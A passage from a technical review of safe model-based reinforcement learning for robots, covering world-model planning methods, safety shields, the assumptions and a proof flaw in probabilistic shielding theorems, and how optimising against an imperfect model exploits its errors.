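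*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports that a fixed cost limit for plans is hard to choose. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critics predict high costs for almost every plan. A strict limit then rules out nearly all plans and the agent stops exploring, while a loose one lets violations rise steeply. Leaving out the critics doesn't solve the problem, because with three-step plans and a limit of 1 per plan, an agent could still collect about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

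The *SPOWL* agent compares its plans with its own policy, which it trains with an augmented Lagrangian objective. The planner simulates several rollouts of the policy and uses their average reward and average cost as thresholds. A plan qualifies if it does at least as well on both. The agent then carries out the planned action only if the critics predict no less reward and no more cost than for the policy's action. Otherwise it takes the policy's action. In tests, more than 60% of actions came from planning. Planning helped most with simple dynamics and when the robot had to push objects, while the policy learned faster on a robot with a complex body.

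These thresholds are relative, so a plan can qualify by being slightly safer than a policy that is still dangerous. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training.

*SPOWL* also tested ways to combine the estimates of several cost critics. Taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, and taking the highest reduced performance, so it uses the average when training the critics. This result is relevant to AMBS, whose shield uses the lower of two critics' values.

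The next table compares *SPOWL* with SafeDreamer after 5 million steps. Reward and cost are per episode for the trained agent. The last two columns show the average cost per 10,000 steps over all of training.

| Task | SPOWL reward | SafeDreamer reward | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL training cost | SafeDreamer training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 133 | 160 |
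| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 280 | 221 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 103 | 71 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 269 | 159 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 113 | 127 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 286 | 260 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 275 | 218 |

*SPOWL* earned more reward than SafeDreamer on every task. On PointGoal1 it nearly matched the reward of an agent with no safety mechanism, which earned 27.5 at a safety cost of 52.3. SafeDreamer failed to learn on DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, two tasks with four-legged robots. Its zero cost on those tasks is weak evidence of safety, since a robot that hardly moves rarely reaches a hazard. On AntGoal1, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and this task can end sooner.

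*SPOWL* did less well on training cost. SafeDreamer had the lower average on five of the seven tasks, although on some of them SafeDreamer hardly moved. Even on PointGoal1, where *SPOWL* did better, *SPOWL* incurred one unit of cost about every 75 steps.

### Training robot policies in a learned video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids these real violations by optimising its policies entirely in a learned world model. It trains *vision-language-action* policies, which are large neural networks that take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output commands for a robot arm. The world model generates video of what the arm would do. The arm is meant to complete the task without touching an obstacle.

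The policy proposes eight control steps at a time, and the world model predicts the eight corresponding video frames. One network scores the frames for task success. Another, the *safety head*, uses the world model's latent state before the movement and the proposed commands to estimate the probability of contact with the obstacle at each step. It doesn't use the predicted frames for those eight steps, although earlier predictions do affect its input in a longer rollout. When the researchers added the predicted future states to its input, safe completions on one test task rose only from 48% to 50%, and overall completions fell from 60% to 58%.

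The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so that a brief collision isn't averaged away over a long safe movement. For each update, the policy produces 16 rollouts from the same starting image. *SafeDojo* scores each rollout's reward and cost by how far they are above or below the group's averages, then subtracts λ times the cost score from the reward score. The limit on average cost is 0.2 and the step size for λ is 0.05, so an average cost of 0.5 raises λ by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.015.

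Because the cost score is relative, it shows only which rollouts are more dangerous than the others. If all 16 were equally dangerous, their cost scores would all be zero, and even a large λ would have no effect on that update.

Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value of λ mattered a lot. On one task, the safe completion rate was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Letting λ adapt made less difference. In a separate test on that task, the rate was 48% with an adaptive λ and 46% with a fixed one.

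The safety head and world model were trained on 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. Adapting to the real robot took another 50 demonstrations per task, none with collisions. By comparison, training one policy with *SafeVLA*, a constrained method without a world model, involved 4,282 unsafe simulated trajectories.

The simulated benchmark has 16 tasks at two levels. At Level I the obstacle is near the target object, and at Level II it is farther away but in the arm's path. All methods trained only on Level I. *SafeDojo* completed 53.25% of Level I episodes without a collision, against 45% for *SafeVLA*, the next best. At Level II *SafeDojo* completed 49.62% and *SafeVLA* 49.50%, so the advantage did not clearly carry over to new obstacle positions.

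The difference was larger on real robot arms, in 50 trials over five tasks. *SafeDojo* completed 35 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 18 for *SafeVLA*. *WoVR*, which also trains in a learned world model but has no safety cost, completed 33 trials, only 11 of them safely. This suggests that the safety cost matters, not just training in a world model. But there were only ten trials per task, and *WoVR* trained one policy for each group of tasks, while *SafeDojo* trained one for each task.

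The results also show how far predicted and real safety can diverge. On the task used to tune λ, the final policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit, but in the simulator the arm hit the obstacle in 28% of episodes. The two figures measure different things, but these collisions lasted about 31 steps on average, so the cost with perfect predictions could have been close to 0.28, which is over the limit. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit in the model's predictions doesn't show that the policy meets the original constraint in use.

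### What each approach protects

The same benchmark includes *AEGIS*, a filter that leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its actions as the robot moves. It uses a geometric description of the scene instead of a learned world model. *AEGIS* and *SafeDojo* started from the same policy, so comparing them shows what each kind of protection adds. The figures are averages over the 16 tasks at Level I.

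| Method | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64% | 52% |
| Starting policy with the *AEGIS* filter | 82% | 32% |
| Policy trained by *SafeDojo* | 73% | 65% |

The filter prevented more collisions but left many tasks unfinished. It can block a movement towards the obstacle, but the policy never learns a way around it. Training with predicted cost changes the route the policy takes, which is why *SafeDojo* could reduce collisions and complete more tasks. Once its policy is running, however, nothing blocks an action that would lead to a collision.

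Goodall and Belardinelli write that safety depends on the learned policy in a constrained training method and on the shield in a shielded system. A cost penalty therefore offers little protection until the policy has learned from it. A shield can protect the robot from the first step if its predictions are already good enough. AMBS with a penalty uses both, but they share one cost predictor, so if it misses a hazard, training adds no penalty and the shield does not intervene.

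## What a safety estimate from an imperfect model can guarantee

Suppose the AMBS shield simulates 512 futures for the robot beside the ledge, and the robot stays on the floor in 510 of them. The shield then estimates a 99.6% probability that the proposed action is safe. This estimate can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. The 512 futures are only a sample of what the model could generate, which causes *sampling error*. The model may also be wrong about the floor, which causes *model error*.

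More imagined rollouts reduce only the sampling error. If the real risk of a fall is 20% but the risk under the model is 2%, an estimate from 512 rollouts will typically be within about 0.6 percentage points of 2%. With 100 times as many rollouts, it will typically be within 0.06 points of 2%, which is still about 18 points below the real risk.

Goodall and Belardinelli start with sampling error alone. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the shield can sample futures from the real dynamics and can tell for certain whether each one is safe. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is then within ε of the true probability, provided that the number of futures m satisfies

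m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The published settings are m = 512 and ε = 0.09. Solving for δ gives 2 × exp(−2 × 512 × 0.09²), or about 0.0005. This figure and the others worked out below are calculated from the formulas, not measured. It applies to a single check, so over the 10 million steps of the Atari experiment, the formula would allow about 5,000 estimates to miss by more than the margin. The real number would probably be much lower, because the formula has to hold whatever the true probability is.

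### How small errors add up over many steps

A guarantee from a learned model needs a second condition, on how far the model's predictions are from reality. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose the robot really slides on 10% of its steps across a wet patch and the model predicts 7%. If sliding and not sliding are the only outcomes, the distance is 0.03. With more outcomes, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all of them. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

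The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, turns a limit on this one-step distance into a limit over many steps. Imagine a real robot and a simulated one that start in the same state and follow the same policy. If the distance is at most α in every state, the real and predicted distributions of the next state overlap by at least 1 − α. One can therefore pair up their random outcomes so that both robots move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − α. While they are in the same state, the same holds for the following step. They share the whole path of n steps with a probability of at least (1 − α)ⁿ, and on a shared path either both fall or neither does. The two risks can differ only because of the cases in which the robots separate:

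|real risk − predicted risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ nα

With α = 0.003 and n = 30, the middle expression is 0.086 and the simpler nα is 0.09. The gap grows over longer horizons. At 500 steps, the middle expression is 0.78, while nα is 1.5, which is too large to limit a probability.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track this overlap step by step and show that the worst case can occur. In their example, one system stays in its starting state forever, while the other has a small probability of leaving at each step and never returns. In the ledge example, a real robot might have a 0.003 probability of going over at each step, while the model predicts that it never will. After 30 steps, the real risk is 8.6% and the predicted risk is zero, which is exactly the largest difference the bound allows.

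The lemma also applies when the model is used to train the policy, but the guarantee is much weaker. With AMBS's discount factor of 0.997 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted reward can't exceed 333. If reward predictions are perfect and α = 0.003, the tight bound of Lobel and Parr still allows an error of up to 166 in the model's estimate of a policy's total. The older linear form allows 332, because it keeps adding errors after nearly all of the probability has drifted. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly optimal one by up to twice the tight bound, which is almost the full 333. A model accurate enough for a useful 30-step safety check may therefore guarantee almost nothing about long-run reward.

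### Theorem 2 and a mistake in its proof

Theorem 2 puts the two errors together. It assumes that α is at most ε/n in every state, and it gives half of the margin ε to model error and half to sampling error. Because the sampling error now has to stay within ε/2, the required number of futures is four times as large:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

With a margin of 0.09 and 30 steps, the model must satisfy α ≤ 0.003. With 512 futures, δ is 2 × exp(−512 × 0.09² / 2), or about 0.25, so one check in four could miss by more than the margin.

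The condition on α is too weak by a factor of two. The proof in the appendix mistakenly uses the average distribution of states over the 30 steps to bound the chance of a violation anywhere along the path. It also drops a factor of two when converting between a sum of differences and a total variation distance. The resulting bound on the contribution of model error is nα/2, or 0.045 when α is 0.003, but the contribution in the leaking-state example is 0.086. The correct bound is nα, so model error stays within half the margin only if α is at most ε/(2n), or 0.0015.

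*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* repeats the averaging step but gets the correct constant. It requires the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, another measure of how far one distribution is from another, to be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. For the published settings, this limit is 0.0000045. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the limit on it is again 0.0015.

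The most important error is passing an action whose real risk is above 10%. The figure of 0.25 is much too pessimistic for this error because it covers misses in both directions and every possible true probability. If model error is within 0.045, such an action's risk under the model is above 5.5%. The action passes only if at most 5 of the 512 futures contain a violation, and the exact binomial probability of this is below one in ten million.

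Goodall and Belardinelli claim in an appendix note that 512 futures are enough for δ = 0.01. They rely on a bound they do not print, which covers only overestimates of safety. The formula they do print would require 1,309 futures. The binomial calculation supports their claim, but only if the model meets the condition on α.

They also stress that the theorems let operators choose settings to suit their safety requirements. Operators can choose the number of futures, the margin and the permitted risk, but nobody can set α, which depends on how well the model has learned the real system.

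### What it would take to meet the condition by counting

Theorem 3 says how much data would be enough in a problem with few states, where the model estimates each transition probability by counting. It considers one given state and a fixed policy. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance in that state is at most α if the agent has tried each relevant action there at least m times, where

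m ≥ (|S|² / α²) × ln(2|A||S| / δ)

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The theorem exempts actions that the policy almost never takes. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the dependence on |S| makes the result unwieldy, but in a grid world where each state has only four possible next states, 4 can replace |S|.

With four next states, four actions, 95% confidence and α = 0.003, the formula requires about 11.5 million visits to each state-action pair. The Atari experiment had only 10 million steps per agent in total. The 11.5 million figure is for one state, but Theorem 2 requires the limit to hold in every state. For a grid of 100 squares, spreading the 5% chance of failure over all squares raises the requirement to about 20 million visits per pair, or nearly 8 billion in total.

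The printed formula is twice as strict as its proof requires. But the corrected limit of α = 0.0015 multiplies the required number of visits by four, so each pair in a single state would still need about 23 million visits.

Counting usually reaches the required accuracy with far fewer visits than the proof requires. If the four next states are equally likely, the average distance between the counted and true probabilities falls to 0.003 after about 53,000 visits, less than 1/200 of the number the formula gives. That is still a lot of visits to a state next to a ledge. Goodall and Belardinelli leave an experimental test of their results for small problems to future work. Counting is impossible with continuous states, but comparable data requirements exist for some kinds of dynamics, including linear systems and, under calibration conditions, Gaussian processes.

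### Why a model can fail the condition and still be useful

If a model meets the theorems' conditions, its safety estimates are reliable, but a model that doesn't meet them may still give good estimates.

Suppose the robot's real motion and the model are both deterministic, and the model predicts the robot's position 1 cm too far to the left at every step. The real and predicted next states never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Yet the shield's output would still be correct in the middle of the room. A model that errs on the cautious side by predicting too many falls may also violate the condition badly, but the result is unnecessary braking.

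A version of the simulation lemma in Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, shows more exactly which errors matter. Jiang states it for total reward. For the risk of a violation within n steps, the same reasoning gives

real risk − predicted risk = sum over steps t of E[ Σ (P(s′ | sₜ) − P̂(s′ | sₜ)) × W(s′) ]

The inner sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the real probability of reaching s′, and P̂ is the predicted one. The expectation is over the states sₜ that the real system visits under the policy, up to the first violation. W(s′) is the model's estimate of the risk from s′ over the remaining steps, which is 1 if s′ is unsafe.

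An error in a state that the policy never reaches has no effect. In a state that it does reach, an error matters only if it shifts probability between next states with different risks. Suppose the model is off by 0.2 on whether the robot drifts one tile left or right in the middle of the room, but assigns both tiles the same risk. This error contributes nothing. If the robot then spends five steps beside the ledge, and the model underestimates the chance of going over by 0.01 at each step, these errors contribute at most 0.05. The simple limit nα would use the largest error anywhere, 0.2, and give 6, which is meaningless as a limit on a probability.

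Goodall and Belardinelli make the same point. They call their assumption quite strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the part of the state space relevant to safety. The model can then be inaccurate across most of the room, but it still has to be very accurate beside the ledge, where data is scarce.

### What the theorems leave out

Theorem 2 concerns the dynamics and assumes that the shield can recognise an unsafe state. In AMBS, that depends on a learned cost predictor, whose errors can make the shield miss a fall even if the model of how the robot moves is perfect. A future counts as unsafe only if its total score reaches 9.17. If the predictor outputs 9 instead of 10 for a fall at the next step and no further cost follows, the future counts as safe. For a fall at step 14, discounting makes the check more sensitive, and even an output of 9.5 is too low.

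The theorem does not cover the safety critics either. The limit on α applies to predicted steps, but the second half of the 30-step check relies on the critics, and no theorem limits their error. Goodall and Belardinelli say only that the check extends beyond the simulated steps if the critics accurately capture the later costs. Even then, an accurate average can hide a large risk. Restricting the guarantee to the 15 simulated steps would relax the corrected limit on α to 0.003, but the guarantee would then not cover a ledge 20 steps away.

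A less obvious gap concerns the first action. In Theorem 2, α measures the model's error after averaging over the actions the policy might take, whereas the AMBS check begins every future with the action the policy has just proposed. Suppose the policy swerves towards the ledge once in 1,000 visits to a state, and the model is completely wrong about where a swerve leads. This adds at most 0.001 to the averaged error, which is within the limit. But when the policy proposes a swerve, all 512 futures start with a wrong prediction. A guarantee for the check itself would need the model to be accurate for each proposed action separately.

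The theorems also don't cover what happens after an action fails the safety check. According to *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, the agent then stays safe if the backup policy has converged. Convergence means only that further training no longer changes the policy much. AMBS trains its backup policy in the same learned model, so the policy can converge to a way of braking that works in the model but fails on the real floor.

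### Camera images and the meaning of a low training loss

The first three theorems assume that the agent observes the full state. A single camera image may not show how fast the robot is moving, so a world model summarises the history of images and actions in a latent state. Theorem 4 shows that the distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next physical state is no larger than the distance between the corresponding distributions of the next latent state. This holds because applying the same rule to two distributions can't move them further apart.

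This requires the latent state to contain everything that the history reveals about the physical state. The proof also uses the same rule to translate latent states into physical ones in both the real system and the model. Suppose the robot drove through a puddle ten seconds ago and its wheels are still wet, but the latent state contains no information about the puddle. The model may predict the next latent state perfectly and still underestimate the chance of a slide, because the latent state is the same whether the wheels are wet or dry.

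At each step, DreamerV3 is trained to reduce the KL divergence between the latent state it predicts before the next image arrives and the one it infers from that image. A low loss is not enough to establish the condition that Goodall and Belardinelli's theorems require, although the loss seems to measure the right quantity and is their reason for hoping that the theorems apply.

If the world is random, even a perfect model has a loss above zero. For example, the robot slides 10% of the time on the wet patch. If the next image always shows whether it slid, a model that predicts exactly 10% has an average loss of 0.325. A model that predicts 7% has a loss of 0.331, less than 2% higher, although its total variation distance of 0.03 is 20 times the corrected limit. On a real system nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so nobody can work out the model's error from a loss of 0.331 alone. DreamerV3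 also uses a technique called free bits, which stops training from reducing this part of the loss once it is below a set threshold.

Jiang describes a related problem for models that learn the encoder and the latent dynamics together without reconstructing the image. Training can lower such a model's loss by making the latent states easy to predict. In the extreme case, the encoder could map every image to the same latent state, which would be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the ledge. DreamerV3's image reconstruction loss discourages this, but a narrow ledge may fill only a few pixels and have little influence on that loss.

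Many other models predict a single next state and are trained on squared error. Jiang argues that, without further assumptions, minimizing this loss does not ensure a small total variation distance, and considers this a likely reason why model errors build up so badly in practice. In experiments Jiang cites, Talvitie (2017) found that models trained on raw pixels often generate images that the real system could never produce. Squared error is a reasonable substitute if states that are close together also have similar values. This is true in most of a room, but not at the edge of the floor, where nearby states can have very different values.

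Some world models are trained only to predict future rewards, not observations. Jiang constructs a case in which the true model has a higher loss than a wrong one, and the case works equally well with costs in place of rewards. Suppose an obstacle is behind a corner, on the left or on the right with equal probability, and the robot in the recorded data turned left or right at random. The true model places the obstacle on one side at random, which is the wrong side half of the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that places half an obstacle on each side always predicts a cost of 1/2, so its error is 1/4. A policy that looks first and then takes the free side has no real cost, but the wrong model predicts a cost of 1/2 for it, and unlimited data would not correct this.

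Finally, a training loss is an average over recorded data, while Theorem 2 needs a limit that holds in every state. Suppose one record in 1,000 comes from beside the ledge. A model that is off by 0.5 there and exact everywhere else has an average distance of 0.0005, which is within the corrected limit of 0.0015. Jiang notes that an average over the data is informative about a policy only if the data covers the states that the policy visits. A policy that drives along the ledge more often than the recorded robot did will encounter the 0.5 error more often than once in 1,000 steps.

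## Why optimising and checking with the same model compounds its errors

Suppose the model places the edge of the floor 20 cm further out than it really is. A route 10 cm beyond the real edge is shorter than any safe route, so training steers the robot towards it. The route also appears to stay on the floor in the model, so the shield allows it. Most errors elsewhere in the room have neither effect, but training searches for behaviour that the model rates highly, which leads it to errors like this one.

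This is *model exploitation*, which *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes as a well-known challenge on real robots. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points to a reason it is hard to avoid. Improving a policy requires a model that is accurate for actions better than the current ones, and the records may contain few of those.

### Twenty shortcuts

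Suppose the robot can choose among twenty shortcuts past the ledge. Each has a real fall probability of 15% and the limit is 10%, so none is acceptable. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

For one shortcut picked in advance, the check works fairly well. The estimate falls below the limit only if the model underestimates the risk by more than 5 points, which has a probability of 0.106. But with twenty unacceptable shortcuts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.894²⁰, or about 0.89, and an optimiser searching for a fast crossing within the limit will find it. If the optimiser picks the shortcut with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages about 7.5%, half the real risk, even though the model has no bias.

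Rechecking the chosen shortcut with the same model repeats the same error, and new imagined rollouts would remove only sampling error. A better model helps, but a wider search can cancel the improvement. Reducing the standard deviation of the model's error to 2 points lowers the probability that an unacceptable shortcut passes from 0.89 to 0.12, but searching 400 shortcuts instead of 20 raises it to 0.92. Policy training searches even more widely, although similar routes share much of their error and so aren't separate chances for an unacceptable route to pass.

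A second model with independent errors of the same size would pass the chosen shortcut only 10.6% of the time. The table shows the probability that the robot ends up on an unacceptable shortcut. In the first column of figures, the agent submits one shortcut that the first model has passed and gives up if the second check rejects it. In the other column, it can try the next shortcut after each rejection.

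| Second check | One attempt | All shortcuts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model again | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Second model, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Second model, independent errors | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The middle row is closer to what an agent can expect from two models trained on the same records. If the robot has never driven near part of the ledge, neither model has data from there, and both may fill the gap in the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, call this a common-mode failure and trace it to shared data and shared representations. They also note that a model can be well calibrated on average but not for the plans the optimiser selects. Few experiments in the works they review measure both the model's confidence about dangerous actions and the real risk of the plans chosen on that basis.

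### Signals that come from the same model

The signs an agent uses to detect that its model is unreliable can fail along with the model if they come from the same data. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle. Cao and Bansal trained the car's world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone, absent from the training data, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as the model expects.

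UNISafe and ACoFi are safety filters that adapt to signs of model error, but in one test the car hit an obstacle with either filter. UNISafe treats a state as unsafe when the members of an ensemble disagree about it, and the disagreement stayed low across the whole map, including a slippery zone. ACoFi becomes stricter when a state's estimated safety value differs from the target used to train the estimate. Both quantities depend on the same learned dynamics, so they can match closely and still be wrong about the real car. The test involved a change in the environment rather than an optimiser that exploits model errors, but it shows why agreement within a model, or among models trained on the same data, is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

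A safety predictor can also score well in tests but be a poor guide for choosing actions. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured detection and choice separately for simulated robot arms. The policy proposes 16 candidate movements, and a learned critic estimates how likely each is to break a safety constraint, for example by pushing an object the arm should leave alone. The critic's score is the probability that it rates a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

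Critics given the proposed movement scored between 0.778 and 0.864 when all situations were pooled, but only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking the 16 candidate movements within a single situation. A critic that was not given the proposed movement also reached 0.864 on the pooled situations, so the high scores reflected how dangerous the situation was rather than which movement was safe. Learned models that predicted the outcome of each movement ranked the candidates no better.

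Bolla also used the simulator as a perfect model and then added errors to the object positions it started from. With a median error of 2.35 mm, it still recognised when the policy's first choice was unsafe, with a score of 0.95. But when the first choice was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, it found one only 61% of the time, down from 100% without the errors. Random choice would have found one 28% of the time. Small errors can therefore spoil the choice of an alternative while having little effect on warnings. The learned critics may have struggled partly because only 1,641 of 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates. These critics weren't used to train the policy they judged, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of using one model for both jobs. It does show that a good average score on recorded states is little guide to how a check will perform when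 its output is used to select actions.

### What the exploitability theorems prove

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition that doesn't depend on any particular optimiser. Write J(π) for the expected total discounted reward of a policy π in the real system and Ĵ(π) for the same total in the model. The real system and the model are *exploitable*, for a given reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

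J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The first policy is better in reality, and the second is better in the model.

No reversal is possible if all policies have the same value, either in reality or in the model. Nor is one possible if the model ranks all policies in the same order as reality, which makes the two *equivalent*. Outside these simple cases, the question is whether a model can rank policies imperfectly without ever reversing a pair, for example by giving equal values to two policies that differ in real value.

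The answer is no for the set of all non-stationary policies, whose rule for choosing actions can change from one step to the next. It is also no for any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which every action probability can move slightly up or down. Suppose a small change to a policy in such a region raises its value in reality and lowers it in the model. Making that change and making the opposite change then give a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the two values always rise and fall together, and the proof shows that the model and reality must then rank all policies identically, which is the case already set aside. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still contain such a region.

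For finite sets of policies, the result is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The counterexample contains no exploitation, although the paper states that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets". It has two states, each with one action that earns a reward. One policy picks the rewarded action in both states, another in only one state, and a third in neither. Every possible model ranks these three policies in the same order. The example shows that some finite sets have no imperfect ranking without reversals, but it does not show that reversals are unavoidable. Whether a simple condition would guarantee such a ranking is still unknown.

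The definition of model exploitation follows an earlier one for *reward hacking* by Skalse and colleagues (2022), which compares two reward functions instead of two sets of transition probabilities. A policy π′ hacks a reward if it does better than another policy π on the stated reward but worse on the intended one. Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the real dynamics and giving each state-action pair a new reward equal to how much more often π′ uses it than π does. The new reward then favours π′, although the original reward favours π. Not every case of reward hacking can be turned into model exploitation. If the reward depends only on the action, and each policy takes one fixed action in every state, a wrong model of the dynamics can't affect any policy's value, but a wrong reward still can.

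Many reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also defines *ε-exploitability*, which requires that π be better by more than ε in reality and π′ be better by more than ε in the model. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between real and predicted next states for any state and action, and let every reward be between 0 and 1. The *safe horizon* is

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

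A reversal larger than ε is impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count towards the total, is at most H. The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its real value. For a reversal of more than ε, the errors for the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. The horizon is short enough if the lemma rules out an error that large.

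For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so δ = 0.003 gives a safe horizon of about 19 steps. AMBS's discount factor gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 over that horizon would require δ to be at most about 0.000009. The bound describes the worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. In two worked examples with an effective horizon of 10 steps, the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest reversals among the policies considered were 0.66 and 4.35.

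The theorems concern how policies rank by total reward, not whether a policy satisfies a constraint. A model might wrongly rank a route along the left wall above a slightly faster one along the right wall, yet both routes may be safe. If two routes have real risks of 12% and 14% and the model estimates 2% and 4%, it ranks them correctly, but both pass a 10% limit that they should fail. The theorems also hold with cost in place of reward, so an imperfect model will misjudge which policy is safer for at least one pair, but that doesn't show that either policy breaks a limit. The theorems also don't show that training will find a misranked pair, and they cover only systems with finitely many states and actions.

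### A margin wide enough for the whole search

A bound that holds for all candidates at once also holds for whichever one the optimiser picks, but such bounds tend to be wide. In the shortcut example, there is a 95% probability that none of the twenty estimates understates the risk by more than 11.2 percentage points. The limit is only 10%, so a check that added this margin would reject even a shortcut with an estimated risk of zero.

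Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a margin of this kind into policy training. They replace the cost c(s,a) of taking action a in state s with

c(s,a) + γβu(s,a)

where u(s,a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and β reflects how much future cost a wrong prediction could involve. For small problems in which the model counts transitions, they derive u from the number of visits. With high probability, every policy that satisfies the limit with the inflated costs then also satisfies it in reality. A slightly larger u extends this to all the policies that the agent uses during training. One model can therefore serve both purposes safely, at least in theory.

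The formula can produce very large penalties. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, 95% confidence and 1,000 visits to every state-action pair, u is 0.36. If γ is 0.99 and each step has a cost of at most 1, β can be as large as 100. The penalty is then about 36 per step, or about 36 times the largest real cost. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that penalties this conservative may leave no policy that satisfies the limit.

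In practice, the penalty is κ/√n, where n is the number of visits and κ is an adjustable weight. After each episode, κ rises if the real cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. The reported experiments, in simple grid worlds, had no violations during training. But the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this adjustable version, because κ increases only after the robot has exceeded the limit. If κ is too high, it discourages exploration, so the model gets little of the data that would justify a smaller penalty.

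### How the shield shapes the model's data

A shield has a similar effect on the data, because an action's outcome is recorded only if the shield approves the action. Wrongly approving an action can therefore produce evidence of the mistake, while wrongly blocking one does not.

Suppose the model estimates risk by counting falls, and the limit is 10%. The robot has tried one turn near the ledge 20 times and fallen 3 times, although the real risk is 5%. The estimate is 15%, so the shield blocks the turn. Another 20 attempts would typically bring the estimate down to the limit, but the robot never makes them. A second turn has a real risk of 20%, but the robot has fallen only once in 20 attempts. The estimate is 5%, so the shield approves the turn. Ten more attempts typically lead to two more falls, which raise the estimate to 10%.

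False alarms can therefore last indefinitely, and correcting false approvals takes real accidents. Unlike a table of counts, a neural network also uses data from similar states to make its predictions. This can remove a false alarm without anyone trying the blocked action, but it can also create new false alarms.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may become too conservative because it never experiences certain parts of the state space. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate shield can rule out actions that are both safe and optimal. Direct measurements are harder to find. In the experiment by He and colleagues, agents did better when the shield came on gradually. This fits the account above, but the experiment measured reward during training, not how many safe actions the shield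 blocked. A gradual start could also help in other ways, such as by interrupting the agent less often.

The poorer predictions of their perfectly shielded agent are also only suggestive evidence. The researchers judged the predicted images by eye, for one starting image and one sequence of ten actions. They suggest that the difference could come from the agent's lack of experience with unsafe states, but also from training the latent shield's model to recognise violations, which may have made it represent dangerous states more accurately.

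*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that, in a game where the agent eats apples and must avoid collisions, policies trained behind a shield did not learn the safety constraints if they received no feedback about blocked actions. When the agent got a negative reward for each action the shield blocked, violations fell significantly. This penalty makes the policy less dependent on the shield, but the policy also learns the shield's mistakes. If the shield wrongly blocks a safe turn, the policy learns to stop proposing it, and the false alarm becomes harder to notice.

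The shield can also corrupt the records. Suppose the robot proposes speeding up beside the ledge, the backup policy brakes instead, and the robot stays on the floor. If the agent stores the proposed action with that result, the model learns that speeding up there is safe. Wang and colleagues warn about this confusion. A model of the physical dynamics must be trained on the action the robot carried out.

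The pseudocode that He and colleagues published has this problem. It sends the replacement action to the environment but stores the proposed one, so the model would learn the wrong dynamics. The mismatch may just be a slip in the notation. Storing the replacement action instead would not be enough, because the same record also contains the negative reward for the shield's intervention, which would then penalise the safe choice. The agent would need to store the two actions separately, and use the executed one to learn the dynamics and the proposed one for the penalty.

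### When optimisation corrects the model

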